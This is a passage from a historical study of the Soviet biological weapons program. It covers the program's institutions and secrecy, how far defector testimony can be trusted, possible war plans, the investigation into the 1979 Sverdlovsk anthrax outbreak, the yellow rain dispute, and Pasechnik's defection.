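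If the United States had kept its biological weapons program, it probably would not have signed a ban in 1972. The Soviet Union would then have been breaking no law, and might have put more of the work in military institutes and less behind a civilian front. It is also conceivable that the doubters in the Soviet high command would have closed a poor program, or that Brezhnev would have seen less to gain from racing an active competitor. No known evidence supports either possibility, but the record is too thin to rule them out.

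The archives of the Russian Ministry of Defense could settle much of this question, but they are closed. Russia has also made it a crime to disclose information about the old offensive program, according to FAS. The files should contain the decrees of 1967 and 1971, Ovchinnikov's memorandum and the GRU's assessments of American activity after November 1969. An assessment that relied on Polyakov would show that the deception had reached the people who decided to expand the program. If the GRU instead told the minister of defense that the Americans had stopped, and he backed the expansion knowing this, there would be a much stronger case that the Soviets expanded the program because they saw an opportunity.

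## What the Soviet program built and whether it could have been used

The expansion that Ovchinnikov and Smirnov won in 1971 lasted about twenty years. It gave the Soviet Union a large scientific workforce, factories that could switch to making weapons if war seemed near, and a stock of weapons that used unaltered microbes. Historians know a fair amount about the workforce and the factories, less about the weapons, and almost nothing for certain about how the General Staff meant to use them.

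### Ministries, institutes and staff

Leitenberg divides the program into four main parts: institutes under the ministries of Defense, Agriculture and Health, and the nominally civilian Biopreparat. Together they had 40 to 50 facilities for research, development and production, as well as a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. The Defense Ministry's 15th Directorate supervised Biopreparat, paid for it and supplied most of its staff.

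Smithson gives a fuller breakdown, much of it from Ken Alibek, a military doctor who became deputy director of Biopreparat, moved to the United States, and described the program in a memoir, *Biohazard* (1999).

| Body | Part in the program | Institutions | Staff on weapons work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | Research and production behind an industrial front | Just under 40 | About 30,000 |
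| Ministry of Defense | Direction, funding, testing and military institutes | About 12 | About 15,000 |
| Ministry of Agriculture | Weapons against crops and livestock | 6 | About 10,000 |
| Ministry of Health | Search for microbes of military interest | About 12 | No figure |
| Academy of Sciences | Research | 5 | No figure |

These institutions total about 75, with 55,000 staff, but Smithson gives 40 to 50 facilities and 65,000 people for the whole program. Many institutes probably did a little weapons work beside their ordinary research, so the number of facilities depends on which of them one counts. The other 10,000 people in her total may have worked for the Ministry of Health and the Academy, though she does not say so.

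*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history in Strategic Studies Quarterly, also gives the figure of 65,000 but specifies that it includes support staff, so the number of scientists was much smaller. The figure for the Ministry of Agriculture is the least reliable. Smithson cites only Alibek for it, and Carus (2014), in another review also titled *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, points out that the history contains nothing on the ministry's work. Even if the true total was half the usual estimate, the Soviet program employed about sixty times as many people as Iraq's, which had about 500.

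Biopreparat reported to a ministry for the medical and microbiological industries, and its plants exported some of the medicines and veterinary products that served as their cover. The KGB obtained microbes for the program from abroad, and one of its directorates guarded the sites and spied on the staff. The Ministry of Justice kept special courts, judges and lawyers for any legal matter involving the facilities.

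### Graded secrecy

The biological program was classified above Soviet nuclear weapons because, Zilinskas explains, nuclear weapons were legal and biological weapons were about to become illegal. Officials needed a special clearance, known as F, and very few had it in the years when the leadership decided to expand the program.

The scientists passed through four levels of access. New recruits, who came from the best universities, believed they would study how microbes cause disease. At the second level they heard the cover story that the work was for defense against America, and they learned that it was offensive only at the third. At the fourth they received details of particular weapons. Few people knew everything that went on in their own institute. Smithson reports that one scientist vomited within minutes of learning of the weapons program.

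Many of the scientists objected privately but feared terrible consequences if they quit. They lived in closed cities that did not appear on maps, with good pay and access to shops that ordinary citizens could not use. No newspaper or member of parliament could have helped them, and none of the program's senior people escaped abroad until 1989.

This system hid the violation from other governments, but it also left most Soviet officers unaware of a weapon they might have had to use.

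### Reserve factories and the plan of 1987

Biological agents decay in storage, so Soviet readiness depended largely on factories, as American readiness had on the plant at Pine Bluff. The Soviet Union kept some stocks, but Leitenberg considers its reserve plants a key element of the program. At least seven or eight of them were ready to begin large-scale production within a year if the leadership expected a major war with the United States. The Soviets tested the plants' readiness from time to time.

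A reserve plant is hard to judge under the BWC, because Article I bans agents, weapons and means of delivery but does not mention factories. A government could claim that an idle plant was for vaccines. The Soviet Union could not have defended that claim, since it also held stocks and weapons, but a more careful violator might keep only the factory and a plan for using it.

Soviet leaders may have been thinking along these lines. Politburo papers show that in November 1986 officials were discussing a proposal to destroy the stockpile and keep the rest of the program, but they apparently did not begin destroying it until late 1989. According to Smithson, Mikhail Gorbachev approved a five-year plan worth about a billion dollars in the winter of 1987 to develop new agents and build two more production facilities. The two policies are compatible, because stocks are hard to explain to an inspector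 and new factories would have made them easier to replace.

Our knowledge of the plan seems to rest on Alibek's account. The Politburo papers prove that Gorbachev knew the program was offensive and illegal, but they do not confirm the budget. A billion dollars over five years is $200 million a year, or about $3,000 for each of the supposed 65,000 staff. The budget therefore probably covered only new construction and research, unless the conversion into dollars is misleading, which is quite possible because the Soviet state set prices. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the cost of the whole program.

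### What the scientists were asked to achieve

The leadership wanted diseases that were harder to recognize, treat and vaccinate against, and microbes that survived better outside a laboratory. Some groups also tried to combine traits from different organisms, and others hoped to affect victims' mood or behavior.

Leitenberg observes that virtually every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in the American program before 1969. But the Americans had relied on older methods of selection, while the Soviet scientists used genetic engineering. According to FAS, no other national program did. Igor Domaradskij proposed the main program of genetic work in 1975, and the secret interagency council approved it.

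The Soviet scientists had some success in the laboratory. Western specialists who later visited the institutes were appalled by the purpose of the work but impressed by what the staff had achieved with poor equipment. Turning a laboratory result into a dependable weapon was harder. Carus explains that microbes are more difficult to work with than atoms because a living organism may unexpectedly gain or lose a trait, and a weapons designer needs predictability above all. He adds that the Soviets lacked much of the necessary skill at the end of the 1960s.

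By Leitenberg's count, the Soviet Union had tested thirteen agents together with means of delivering them by 1990, but its stockpile still consisted of traditional types that had not been genetically modified. The eight agents that Zilinskas lists as first turned into weapons after 1972 all cause natural diseases too, half of them diseases of farm animals.

Smithson's account is somewhat more alarming. Relying on Alibek, Popov and others, she writes that a few drug-resistant versions of older agents did become weapons. But she agrees that the most novel creations never reached production before the Soviet economy collapsed in 1991 and the money ran out. The accounts therefore differ over modest improvements to known weapons. Ovchinnikov had promised that the research would transform the arsenal, but on either account it had made rather little difference after nearly twenty years.

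### How far to trust the insiders

Four insiders have shaped most of what outsiders believe about the program, and each is most reliable about what he could see in his own job.

Vladimir Pasechnik, the institute director who defected in 1989, was the first senior insider to speak to British and American officials, so he cannot have copied his story from an earlier defector. He knew his institute's work directly but high policy only second-hand.

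Domaradskij stayed in Russia and published a memoir there. He is the main source for the claim that the program was unproductive before 1971. He was close to the decisions about genetic research, but he had proposed the new research himself, so he had some reason to judge the earlier work harshly.

Serguei Popov did research on altered microbes and has described it in interviews. Alibek recalled hearing Popov present results at a meeting in 1989, and the two men's accounts of that research support each other. But Popov was a scientist, and his testimony contains little about military plans.

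Alibek claimed the widest knowledge of the program, and the claim is believable because he was one of the few people at the top of Biopreparat who could see all of it. Other evidence supports much of his account. American officials visited the plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan under a program to secure or dismantle former Soviet weapons sites, and found very large production capacity. Visits to other sites confirmed the civilian cover and the scale of the construction. Smithson visited 16 former weapons facilities and interviewed more than a hundred of their scientists.

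His numbers are less reliable. The CIA and the U.S. Department of Defense concluded that he had exaggerated how much the Soviet Union could or did produce each year. The visits to Stepnogorsk do not settle this, because the size of a factory shows only how much it could have made. Historians also dispute his claims about long-range missiles.

A defector has an incentive to exaggerate, since the governments that receive him value him for what he knows. Alibek might also have exaggerated without knowing it. Smithson notes that managers across the Soviet economy routinely falsified production records to meet their targets, so as a deputy director in Moscow he may have read figures that his own factories had inflated. Nobody has shown that this happened in Biopreparat, but it would explain how he could be right about the buildings and wrong about the output.

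The history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas is the best check on these accounts. They interviewed about a dozen former program scientists and dozens of other people, and had Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992. Carus calls it the most comprehensive single account so far, but not a complete or definitive one. Most of the interviewees were bench scientists and their managers, and for some projects they found only code names. The book does not cover the intelligence services' laboratories, which presumably prepared for assassination and covert operations. Because the military institutes remain closed, it is stronger on Biopreparat than on the defense ministry, which would have used the weapons.

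### Five kinds of war

Leitenberg and Zilinskas asked the former scientists how the Soviet Union planned to use the weapons. None had the clearance to know, though several had picked up ideas from military colleagues in conversation. According to them, the General Staff prepared for five types of war:

1. An immediate, full-scale nuclear war.
2. A long nuclear war involving all the armed forces.
3. A major war in one or more regions with limited use of nuclear weapons.
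4. A major conventional war.
5. A local conventional war.

Zilinskas conjectures about how the Soviet Union might have used biological weapons. It did not develop them for fighting between small units at the front, which leaves attacks on an enemy's rear areas and attacks meant to decide a whole war.

In a full-scale nuclear exchange, the Soviet biological weapons would have been used to sicken the survivors. The General Staff thought the military balance favored the United States, so it had reason to expect the Soviet Union to come out of such a war in worse condition. A contagious disease among the surviving Americans might have reduced the difference. If the war went on, the Soviet Union could also have attacked crops and livestock to deprive the survivors of food.

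In a war with limited nuclear use, the most likely targets were ports, airfields and depots behind the front. An agent that made the defenders ill would leave the runways and stores intact for advancing Soviet troops. Zilinskas thinks the Soviets would have used lethal agents against military bases away from cities, to reduce the risk that NATO would answer with nuclear weapons. These attacks would have been a larger version of the island scenario that Admiral Vannoy described to Kissinger in 1969, with the same weakness. The attacker must know days in advance where he will want the enemy to be sick, and then send his own soldiers there.

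The scientists who named China as the target cited its far larger population. Zilinskas thinks the Soviets would have chosen a disease that did not spread from person to person, since no ocean separated the two countries. He doubts they would have used biological weapons in a purely conventional war, but says they might have if a war with China went badly.

The interviews with General Danilevich and the other senior planners offer little evidence because they never mention biology. Zilinskas estimates that about 90 percent of their content concerns nuclear weapons. A major book on Soviet strategy by the Russian analyst Andrei Kokoshin does not mention biological weapons either.

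What Danilevich said about chemical weapons may be the best available clue. He called them a secondary means of war that had lost its significance once nuclear weapons existed. The Soviet Union had thousands of tons of them, he said, because it could not let the Americans be superior, and it would have used them only in retaliation. Senior American officials of the late 1970s had looked at the same stocks and expected the Soviets to use gas even if NATO did not. If Danilevich was right, the size of the stockpile had misled them, and it would be unwise to infer a war plan from the size of the biological program. (He was speaking after the Cold War, when a retired general had every reason to describe Soviet plans as defensive.)

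### Alibek's doctrine and the long-range missile

Alibek wrote that in 1989 he and the general in charge of the 15th Directorate revised a list that sorted agents into three categories: strategic weapons for use against cities, operational weapons for use against forces and services behind the front, and weapons for either purpose. Under the doctrine he described, the Soviet Union would strike some American and NATO targets with both nuclear and biological weapons in a total war, and others with only one of the two.

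Smithson accepts this account and contrasts it with a 1969 estimate in which the CIA judged that Soviet officers were skeptical of biological weapons because the effects were slow and unpredictable, and that political considerations would weigh heavily against using them first. She calls this "far off the mark". That seems unfair to the CIA, because Domaradskij and Zilinskas both report the same skepticism among Soviet commanders in the late 1960s, and Alibek was describing a list from twenty years later.

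The list may well have existed, but by itself it would not show that biological weapons were part of Soviet strategy. The 15th Directorate was responsible for these weapons and would naturally have drawn up plans for them. No evidence has come to light that the officers who planned the country's wars adopted the list.

The dispute matters most for the United States, because only a long-range missile or a covert operation could have delivered the weapons to most of the country. Alibek said that strategic agents were first meant for single-warhead missiles, and that a 1988 decision moved them to the SS-18, the heaviest Soviet intercontinental missile. Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union ever had such a warhead. According to FAS, the history states that no SS-18 system "was ever completed, none was ever tested". The weapons Leitenberg could identify depended on aircraft and could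 not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska. He concludes that the targets must have been in Europe and its surroundings or in China.

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. The Soviet Union could have decided in 1988 to put biological agents on a missile and still had no finished warhead when it collapsed three years later. Alibek may have been right about the plan but given readers the impression that the capability already existed. His claim about the earlier missiles is harder to reconcile with the history.

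The history describes only two delivery systems, and Carus finds it hard to believe that so massive a program had such limited military capability. He argues that the Americans had developed more effective designs and that the Soviets would surely have adopted something better. Other organizations built the missiles, so former Biopreparat scientists would not necessarily have known about a warhead, and the fact that they knew of none is weak evidence that none existed. Still, the claim that one existed needs better evidence than a single memoir.

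### What the weapons added to a nuclear arsenal

Zilinskas notes that by hiding the program, Moscow gained the chance of surprise but lost whatever deterrent value the weapons might have had. It could hardly have announced them after signing the BWC. The weapons could therefore help the Soviet Union only if it used them, whereas its nuclear weapons protected it without being fired.

Soviet biological weapons added very little to the threat against the United States. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads that could destroy American cities within about half an hour but, as far as historians can establish, no biological weapon that could reach most of those cities. The idea of infecting the survivors of a nuclear attack may have helped persuade generals in 1971, but the program never produced the means to do it.

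The reserve factories would also have been useless in the war the General Staff feared most, a nuclear exchange lasting hours, because they needed months to fill their weapons. They would have mattered in a long war, or if a crisis had given several months' warning. In either case, NATO might have noticed the preparations, though probably not what the plants were making.

Europe offered a better opportunity. NATO was poorly prepared for biological attack, and sick crews at ports and airfields could have slowed the arrival of reinforcements. The few days before infected people fall ill would also matter less there than at the front. But NATO had nuclear weapons in Europe, and Soviet leaders could not have been sure that it would treat the deliberate infection of its soldiers as a minor escalation. The Soviet Union already had an overwhelming nuclear advantage over China. Zilinskas suggests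 that nuclear weapons might have been inefficient against troops spread along a 4,300-kilometer border, and politically damaging. But biological weapons would hardly have been less damaging politically, and infected soldiers could have kept fighting until they fell ill.

Unlike nuclear warheads, biological weapons were something Moscow could have used in secret and then denied using. Pasechnik indicated that Soviet doctrine may have included such attacks on cities, and a later Russian intelligence report described covert attacks on crops and livestock. A government might be tempted to make such attacks in peacetime or before a war began. But they need only a small team and a little material, so the Soviet Union could have prepared for them without 65,000 staff and a chain of reserve factories.

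Carus's puzzle, why so large a program had so little to show for it, therefore has two possible answers. The closed military archives may hold evidence of better weapons than historians have found. Or the program may have kept growing because it suited the scientists, factory managers and officers who ran it, and nobody with the authority to stop it had to explain how it would help win a war. The second answer fits the known evidence better, including Ovchinnikov's wish for research money and Brezhnev's habit of leaving military questions to the Ministry of Defense. On that evidence, the Soviet Union gained little military advantage over the United States from its secret weapons, though they could have killed great numbers of people in Europe or China.

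## The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979 and the dispute over its cause

Before 1979 other governments had suspicions about Soviet biological weapons but no physical evidence. In April of that year an accident at a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people in the Urals, killed at least 66 people. Rumors reached outsiders within months, and they argued for fifteen years over whether the victims had inhaled anthrax or eaten it. American intelligence correctly concluded that they had inhaled it, though partly for bad reasons, while some very good scientists were wrong for much of that time.

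### What happened downwind

Anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology institute in the south of Sverdlovsk, during the day on Monday, April 2, 1979. A steady wind was blowing from the north. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* attributes the release to workers removing a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and not replacing it.

The first victims fell ill on April 4. Surgeons operated on two early patients for suspected intestinal blockages but found none. Vladimir Nikiforov, an infectious disease specialist, flew in from Moscow on April 6 and suspected anthrax the next day. Laboratory tests confirmed it on April 10 or 11. The army never told the city's health officials what had escaped. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, they might have saved more people if they had known.

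Patients who died survived an average of about three days after their first symptoms. Many worked at a ceramics factory nearly three kilometers south of the institute. According to the newspaper Dawn, Vasily Ivanov was out walking his dog that day and died little more than a week later.

Doctors sent suspected cases to one city hospital. Sanitation teams visited patients' homes, handed out antibiotics and disinfected kitchens. Undertakers buried the dead in coffins with chlorinated lime in a separate part of a cemetery. Clinics in the worst-hit district offered a vaccine to 59,000 people, and about 80 percent took at least one dose. Police shot stray dogs. Officials seized and burned uninspected meat at checkpoints on the roads from the south. Fire brigades washed trees and the outsides of buildings, an unusual response to contaminated meat. The KGB later confiscated the hospital and public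 health records.

### The account of contaminated meat

The authorities blamed meat from the start. In a leaflet dated April 18, 1979, and printed in 20,000 copies, a district health office told residents not to buy meat, wool or hides from private sellers. In 1980 two Moscow physicians published an article that attributed the outbreak to infected livestock and mentioned no deaths. A Soviet legal journal reported that two people had been convicted of slaughtering sick animals and selling the meat.

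The full Soviet version came in August 1986, when officials let Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had advised Kissinger in 1969, question four of the doctors in Moscow. He recorded their answers in *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (Meselson 1986). They said that fodder had been scarce that winter, so the authorities let private owners buy a feed supplement made from slaughterhouse waste. By their account, a plant in the nearby town of Aramil failed to sterilize one lot of 29 tons, which went on sale on March 25. Sheep and cows caught anthrax from it, their owners slaughtered them illegally, and people bought the meat at private markets. The doctors counted 96 patients: 17 with the skin form, all of whom survived, and 79 with the intestinal form, 64 of whom died. They said that nobody had caught the disease by inhalation and that no soldier had fallen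 ill.

### What American intelligence had

Before the 1979 outbreak, Western analysts suspected the institute in Sverdlovsk of biological weapons research but knew little about what went on there. American newspapers had already named Sverdlovsk as a possible site. In March 1980 American intelligence agencies reviewed the outbreak together, and the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* describes the institute as one that had "long been suspected" of such research. Scientific American therefore slightly overstates the failure when it writes that Western analysts had completely missed any sign that the Soviet Union was making material for biological weapons.

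The first reports of the accident gave little evidence. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) summarizes 32 documents on the outbreak, mostly declassified American papers. In October 1979 the CIA had a Soviet emigrant's story of 40 to 60 deaths and considered it insufficient evidence of an illegal stock. A Russian-language magazine in Frankfurt then reported an explosion at a military site and about a thousand dead. Analysts reviewed satellite pictures and intercepted messages from the previous spring and found roadblocks, decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and a visit to the city by the defense minister, Dmitri Ustinov.

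The committee concluded in March 1980 that the disease was probably inhaled anthrax from an accident at the institute. It reasoned that so many deaths implied a large release, and therefore more anthrax than vaccine research could need, a quantity that Article I of the BWC forbids. The committee saw a "high probability" that an active weapons program was still running there. The State Department agreed that the accident pointed to stocks of a weapon but dissented because it saw no adequate evidence of current production.

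Patients kept falling ill for six weeks, but doctors at the time believed that inhaled anthrax caused symptoms within about six days. The American analysts therefore supposed that the later victims had eaten meat from contaminated cattle, so their account, like the Soviet one, included infected meat.

### The exchange of March 1980

In mid-March 1980, while the parties to the BWC were holding their first review conference in Geneva, the American embassy formally asked the Soviet Foreign Ministry to explain the outbreak. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, the Soviet reply of March 20 acknowledged an anthrax outbreak, attributed it to natural causes, and denied any connection with the treaty. The ministry complained that someone was trying to "cast a shadow" on the BWC.

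By then the story was public. Meselson later blamed leaks from the White House, which some people thought ended any chance of settling the matter quietly. A State Department spokesman at first called the meat explanation "plausible", according to Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?*, but senior officials then said they were not satisfied. The Soviet delegate in Geneva complained of "anti-Soviet hysteria" over the invasion of Afghanistan. Beecher's *US Rejects Soviet Anthrax Claim* (1980) reported at the end of the month that the Carter administration would categorically reject the Soviet account.

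The administration made one sensible proposal, that American and Soviet doctors, public health officials and veterinarians meet in confidence. This was roughly the kind of consultation that Article V of the BWC calls for when parties have a dispute. The Soviet government gave no satisfactory reply, and by August the administration was consulting the British instead. Around 1982 government lawyers examined how to bring formal charges before an international body, but the United States never took the case to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

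### Why good scientists believed it

In 1980 the CIA asked Meselson to look at its evidence. He noticed that none of its sources had described the intestinal cases that the theory of two routes of infection required. This made him doubt the sources, most of whom were passing on what Soviet doctors had told them. An American professor who had arrived in Sverdlovsk with his family in mid-April 1979 had noticed nothing unusual.

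The 1986 talks further impressed Meselson, though an American cable from that September records him saying only that the Soviet story "seemed to hang together" and needed checking. In April 1988 Nikiforov and two colleagues, including Pyotr Burgasov, the deputy health minister who had run the response, presented the story to more than 200 scientists and arms control specialists in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Meselson (1988), *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, then made the case for it in print.

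Meselson had reasonable grounds for thinking the outbreak was natural. Anthrax was common among livestock in the region, with 35 recorded outbreaks between 1956 and 1968. Infected sausage had apparently killed 27 people in the Soviet city of Yaroslavl in 1927, and contaminated bone meal had caused outbreaks among American pigs in 1952. Doctors can hardly tell inhaled from swallowed anthrax by the symptoms. Nikiforov showed photographs of damaged intestines, and the leaflets about meat were genuine documents from April 1979. The American government kept its evidence secret and repeated stories about an explosion and mass deaths that Meselson had reason to doubt. He wrote that Soviet openness could remove "any remaining reasonable doubt" that the outbreak was natural.

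Several of the Americans who met the Soviet doctors were more guarded and thought the visitors had made a plausible case that needed more evidence. Major General David Einsel, a national intelligence officer, also found the account plausible but saw problems with it. In Einsel (1988), *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, a memorandum written two days after the Washington meeting, he pointed out that two-thirds of the victims were men, that nearly all were adults, and that no household had more than one case. Families share their meat, so the pattern looked to him much more like an accident that had exposed people at work. The Soviet doctors said that the man of the house got the biggest portion and that children ate inspected meat at school, but this did not explain why wives so rarely fell ill with their husbands.

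Those household figures came from the doctors, and Meselson wrote them down during his 1986 visit. He also noted that the lymph nodes around victims' lungs and intestines were black and dead, but his 1988 summary mentions only the nodes that drain the intestines. Damage to the chest nodes is the usual sign of inhaled anthrax, so Americans already had an important clue. A pathologist might have recognized it at once from tissue samples, but nobody outside the Soviet Union had any.

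In August 1988 a Soviet official gave the American embassy a long written answer to further questions. According to a cable in the Meselson CBW Archive, he also complained that the United States was late with its own declarations under the BWC. In its 1987 declaration, the Soviet Union had named the Sverdlovsk institute and said that it kept no pathogens.

### The investigation of 1992 and 1993

Meselson had asked for years to visit the city, and he got there in June 1992. His team included his wife, the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin, and Olga Yampolskaya, one of the four doctors who had told him in Moscow that contaminated meat caused the outbreak. They returned in August 1993. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues reported the results in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994).

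The hospital records had been confiscated, so the team had to identify the victims from other sources. The Russian government had a list of 68 dead, compiled from KGB files to compensate the families. The team checked it against gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. Guillemin directed interviews with the relatives and friends of 43 of the dead and with nine survivors or their families. The team removed three people whose tissue did not support the diagnosis and added one unidentified man, for a total of 66 deaths. It also traced 11 survivors.

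The interviewers mainly wanted to know where each person had been in the days before falling ill. The argument that followed has four steps:

1. The team had both a home and a workplace for 66 of the 77 patients. It marked each one's probable daytime location on a map, and 57 fell in a narrow strip about four kilometers long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three others worked elsewhere but lived in the strip.
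2. Beyond the city the same line passed through six villages where livestock had died of anthrax, the farthest 50 kilometers away.
3. Five of the men lived and worked well away from the strip but had attended classes for military reservists at an army base inside it. The classes began on the morning of April 2, so they could not have been exposed there earlier.
4. Records from the city's airport show a wind blowing along the line for most of April 2. Between then and the first illnesses it never did so again, and for the rest of the month it did so in fewer than 2 percent of the readings.

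The third and fourth steps together establish the date. Placing the three extra patients at their homes slightly favored the team's conclusion, but 57 out of 66 would have been enough to support it. Infected meat is very unlikely to have produced such a map. The reservists were in the neighborhood only during the day and had no other connection to it. The first sheep in the farthest village died on April 5, almost at the same time as the first people. The Soviet account required sick animals in March, but the team found no documented diagnosis in an animal before April 5.

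Counted from April 2, the longest incubation period was 43 days, and the most common was nine or ten. Experiments on monkeys in the 1950s, which the analysts of 1980 had overlooked, had shown that spores could survive in the lungs for weeks. Inhalation alone could therefore explain the six weeks of cases.

No victim of inhaled anthrax was younger than 24. The reason remained unclear, though older people may be more susceptible. The team could not interview anyone in Compound 19, where five of the dead had lived.

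| | Soviet doctors, 1986–88 | U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency, 1986 | Meselson and colleagues, 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of the deaths | Eating infected meat | Mostly inhalation, some food | Inhalation |
| Number of deaths | 64 | Reportedly hundreds | At least 66 |
| Area | Markets in the south of the city | Two to three miles or more around the institute | A strip four kilometers long |
| Spores released | None | Up to 10 kilograms | Between a few milligrams and nearly a gram |
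| Army's part in the response | None | Total control within two weeks | Little or none |

The Soviet doctors lied about how the victims had died, but their death count was nearly right, although other estimates are higher. *The sepsis model*, a medical review, cites an estimate of about 250 cases and 100 deaths. The American agency identified the cause correctly but got most of the other details wrong.

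### Preserved tissue and the size of the release

Two Sverdlovsk pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, kept notes and tissue from the autopsies and published their findings in 1993. According to *Does Bacillus anthracis Lethal Toxin Directly Depress Myocardial Function?*, 41 autopsies showed heavy infection and bleeding in the area between the lungs and in the lymph nodes there. This established that the victims had inhaled the anthrax, without relying on maps or weather records.

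Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, reconstructed most of the bacterium's genome from the preserved tissue of two victims. It matched natural Russian strains, and they found no sign of genetic engineering or of selection for drug resistance. This is consistent with the view that the Soviet arsenal used unaltered microbes. The genome does not show what the strain was being used for, since a laboratory testing vaccines might well use the same one.

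The amount of anthrax released mattered more for judging the facility's purpose. Meselson and colleagues estimated it from the number of deaths, and their estimate depended heavily on how few spores can kill a susceptible person. Two sets of animal experiments gave results 150 times apart, so their range is wide. Even the upper end is about one ten-thousandth of the Defense Intelligence Agency's figure. William Patrick, who had worked on anthrax at Fort Detrick for decades, told reporters that he and other experts "hooted" at the Meselson estimate, and Ken Alibek maintained that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

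The two sides may have been arguing about different questions, since a plant can make tons of something and lose only a gram of it through a vent. But in 1980 the many deaths were taken as evidence of a large release, and the large release as evidence of an illegal stock. If Meselson's estimate of the release is anywhere near right, that inference was unsound, even though its conclusion was true. Meselson and colleagues wrote that what the institute had been doing was still unknown.

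Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, told President George H. W. Bush in February 1992 that the American charges were correct. In May he told a newspaper that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause". He said that when he raised the matter with the KGB's chairman at the time, Ustinov was ordered to scrap the plant, but the work moved elsewhere. That same year, the head of Yeltsin's disarmament committee doubted that the military had caused the outbreak. In 1998 General Valentin Yevstigneyev, who had worked at Compound 19 in the 1980s, said that in 1979 its laboratory held only a few ampoules of anthrax for testing vaccines. He also claimed that nobody on the base had fallen ill, but the government's list of the dead includes five people who lived there.

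### Yellow rain

While American officials were pressing the Sverdlovsk charge, they made another that turned out badly. In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in Laos, Vietnam and Cambodia with toxins made by fungi. Refugees, many of them Hmong from Laos, had described a yellow substance that fell from aircraft and made people ill, and an American laboratory had found such toxins in samples from the region. Wampler and Blanton report that a CIA estimate in February 1982 judged that Soviet-made toxins best explained all the evidence, and put the dead in the thousands.

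Meselson and others examined the samples and found that the yellow spots were mostly pollen, whose grains had lost their contents, as they do when a bee digests them. Wild honeybees in Southeast Asia leave their nests in swarms and drop showers of yellow excrement. Other laboratories mostly could not find the toxins again. Wade (1994), in *Method & Madness; Armed With Integrity*, calls this the triumph of one man's science over an administration's "mendacity". Honest error explains the accusation just as well, because the officials had witnesses and a positive test. The charge eventually proved unsubstantiated, as Wampler and Blanton note, though Washington never withdrew it. The bee findings show that the physical evidence for this weapon was worthless, but they do not prove that nobody ever attacked the Hmong.

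### Proving a violation from outside

American analysts used much the same kind of evidence for Sverdlovsk and yellow rain. They had accounts from people who had fled or had spoken to someone who was there, and a few technical findings that seemed to support those accounts. They then chose the explanation that fitted best. This gave the right answer about Sverdlovsk and the wrong one about yellow rain, so neither case alone proves that the method works or that it fails.

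Outsiders could test the yellow rain charge because the samples were in Western laboratories and the bees were in Thailand, but the evidence from Sverdlovsk was in a closed city. Anyone could have consulted the airport's wind records, which Meselson's team obtained from an archive in Colorado. But the records were of little use without the victims' names and workplaces, which the Soviet government withheld for thirteen years. The investigations that Britain proposed in 1969 would not have helped, because they covered only attacks.

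The false accusation about yellow rain also helped protect the Soviet Union from the true one about anthrax. Government lawyers and critics both treated the two accusations as closely linked. The journal that published Meselson's 1988 article ran an editorial beside it calling the evidence for both "largely discredited", while Soviet institutes were still working on new weapons. A reader who had followed the yellow rain affair closely had good reason to distrust the agencies on anthrax, and that distrust would have been misleading.

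Meselson and the agencies were also answering different questions. He wanted to know whether anyone had proved the charge, and in 1988 nobody had. An official deciding whether to pay for vaccines only needed to know whether the charge was likely, and it was always at least likely that the wind had spread the anthrax. Meselson went too far when he suggested that more information would probably confirm the natural explanation. The agencies were wrong to withhold evidence while asking the public to accept their most alarming figures. They had sources to protect, but if they had published more of what they knew in 1980, outside scientists could have corrected the figures and the incubation period early, and might then have found the rest easier to believe.

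## Defectors, inspections and the effort to end the program after 1989

Until 1989 the American and British governments had to judge the Soviet program from satellite pictures, intercepted messages and emigrants' accounts. That year Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's main research institutes, defected to Britain. His evidence led to Western inspections of Biopreparat's laboratories, though never of the military institutes, and helped bring about a public admission by a Russian president.

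### What Pasechnik told the British

Pasechnik ran the Institute of Ultrapure Preparations in Leningrad. On a trip to France he asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris, and within hours he was on his way to England. An anonymous encyclopedia article, *Vladimir Pasechnik*, puts his chance to defect in the summer of 1989, while Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, gives late October. Late October is the better date, since Christopher Davis, a British intelligence officer who helped to debrief him, remembers the autumn. The summer may be when Pasechnik learned that he could travel.

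Davis recalled the debriefing in an interview, PBS Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis*. Analysts had been arguing over whether a Soviet program would be tactical, for use on the battlefield, or strategic, meant to decide a whole war. The first message Davis read about Pasechnik pointed to strategic weapons, and his heart sank. Over the following months Pasechnik described a secret network that stretched across the Soviet Union and had been growing since the early 1970s. It worked on plague and smallpox, both contagious. (Historians have since found little evidence that the Soviet Union could have delivered such weapons to most of the United States.)

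The analysts already knew that a program existed. In 1984 the American government had accused the Soviets of maintaining "an offensive biological warfare program and capabilities", a finding quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*. Davis says that British intelligence firmly agreed by the second half of the 1980s. By his account, the British knew "quite a lot of the bones" but lacked detail, especially about weapons.

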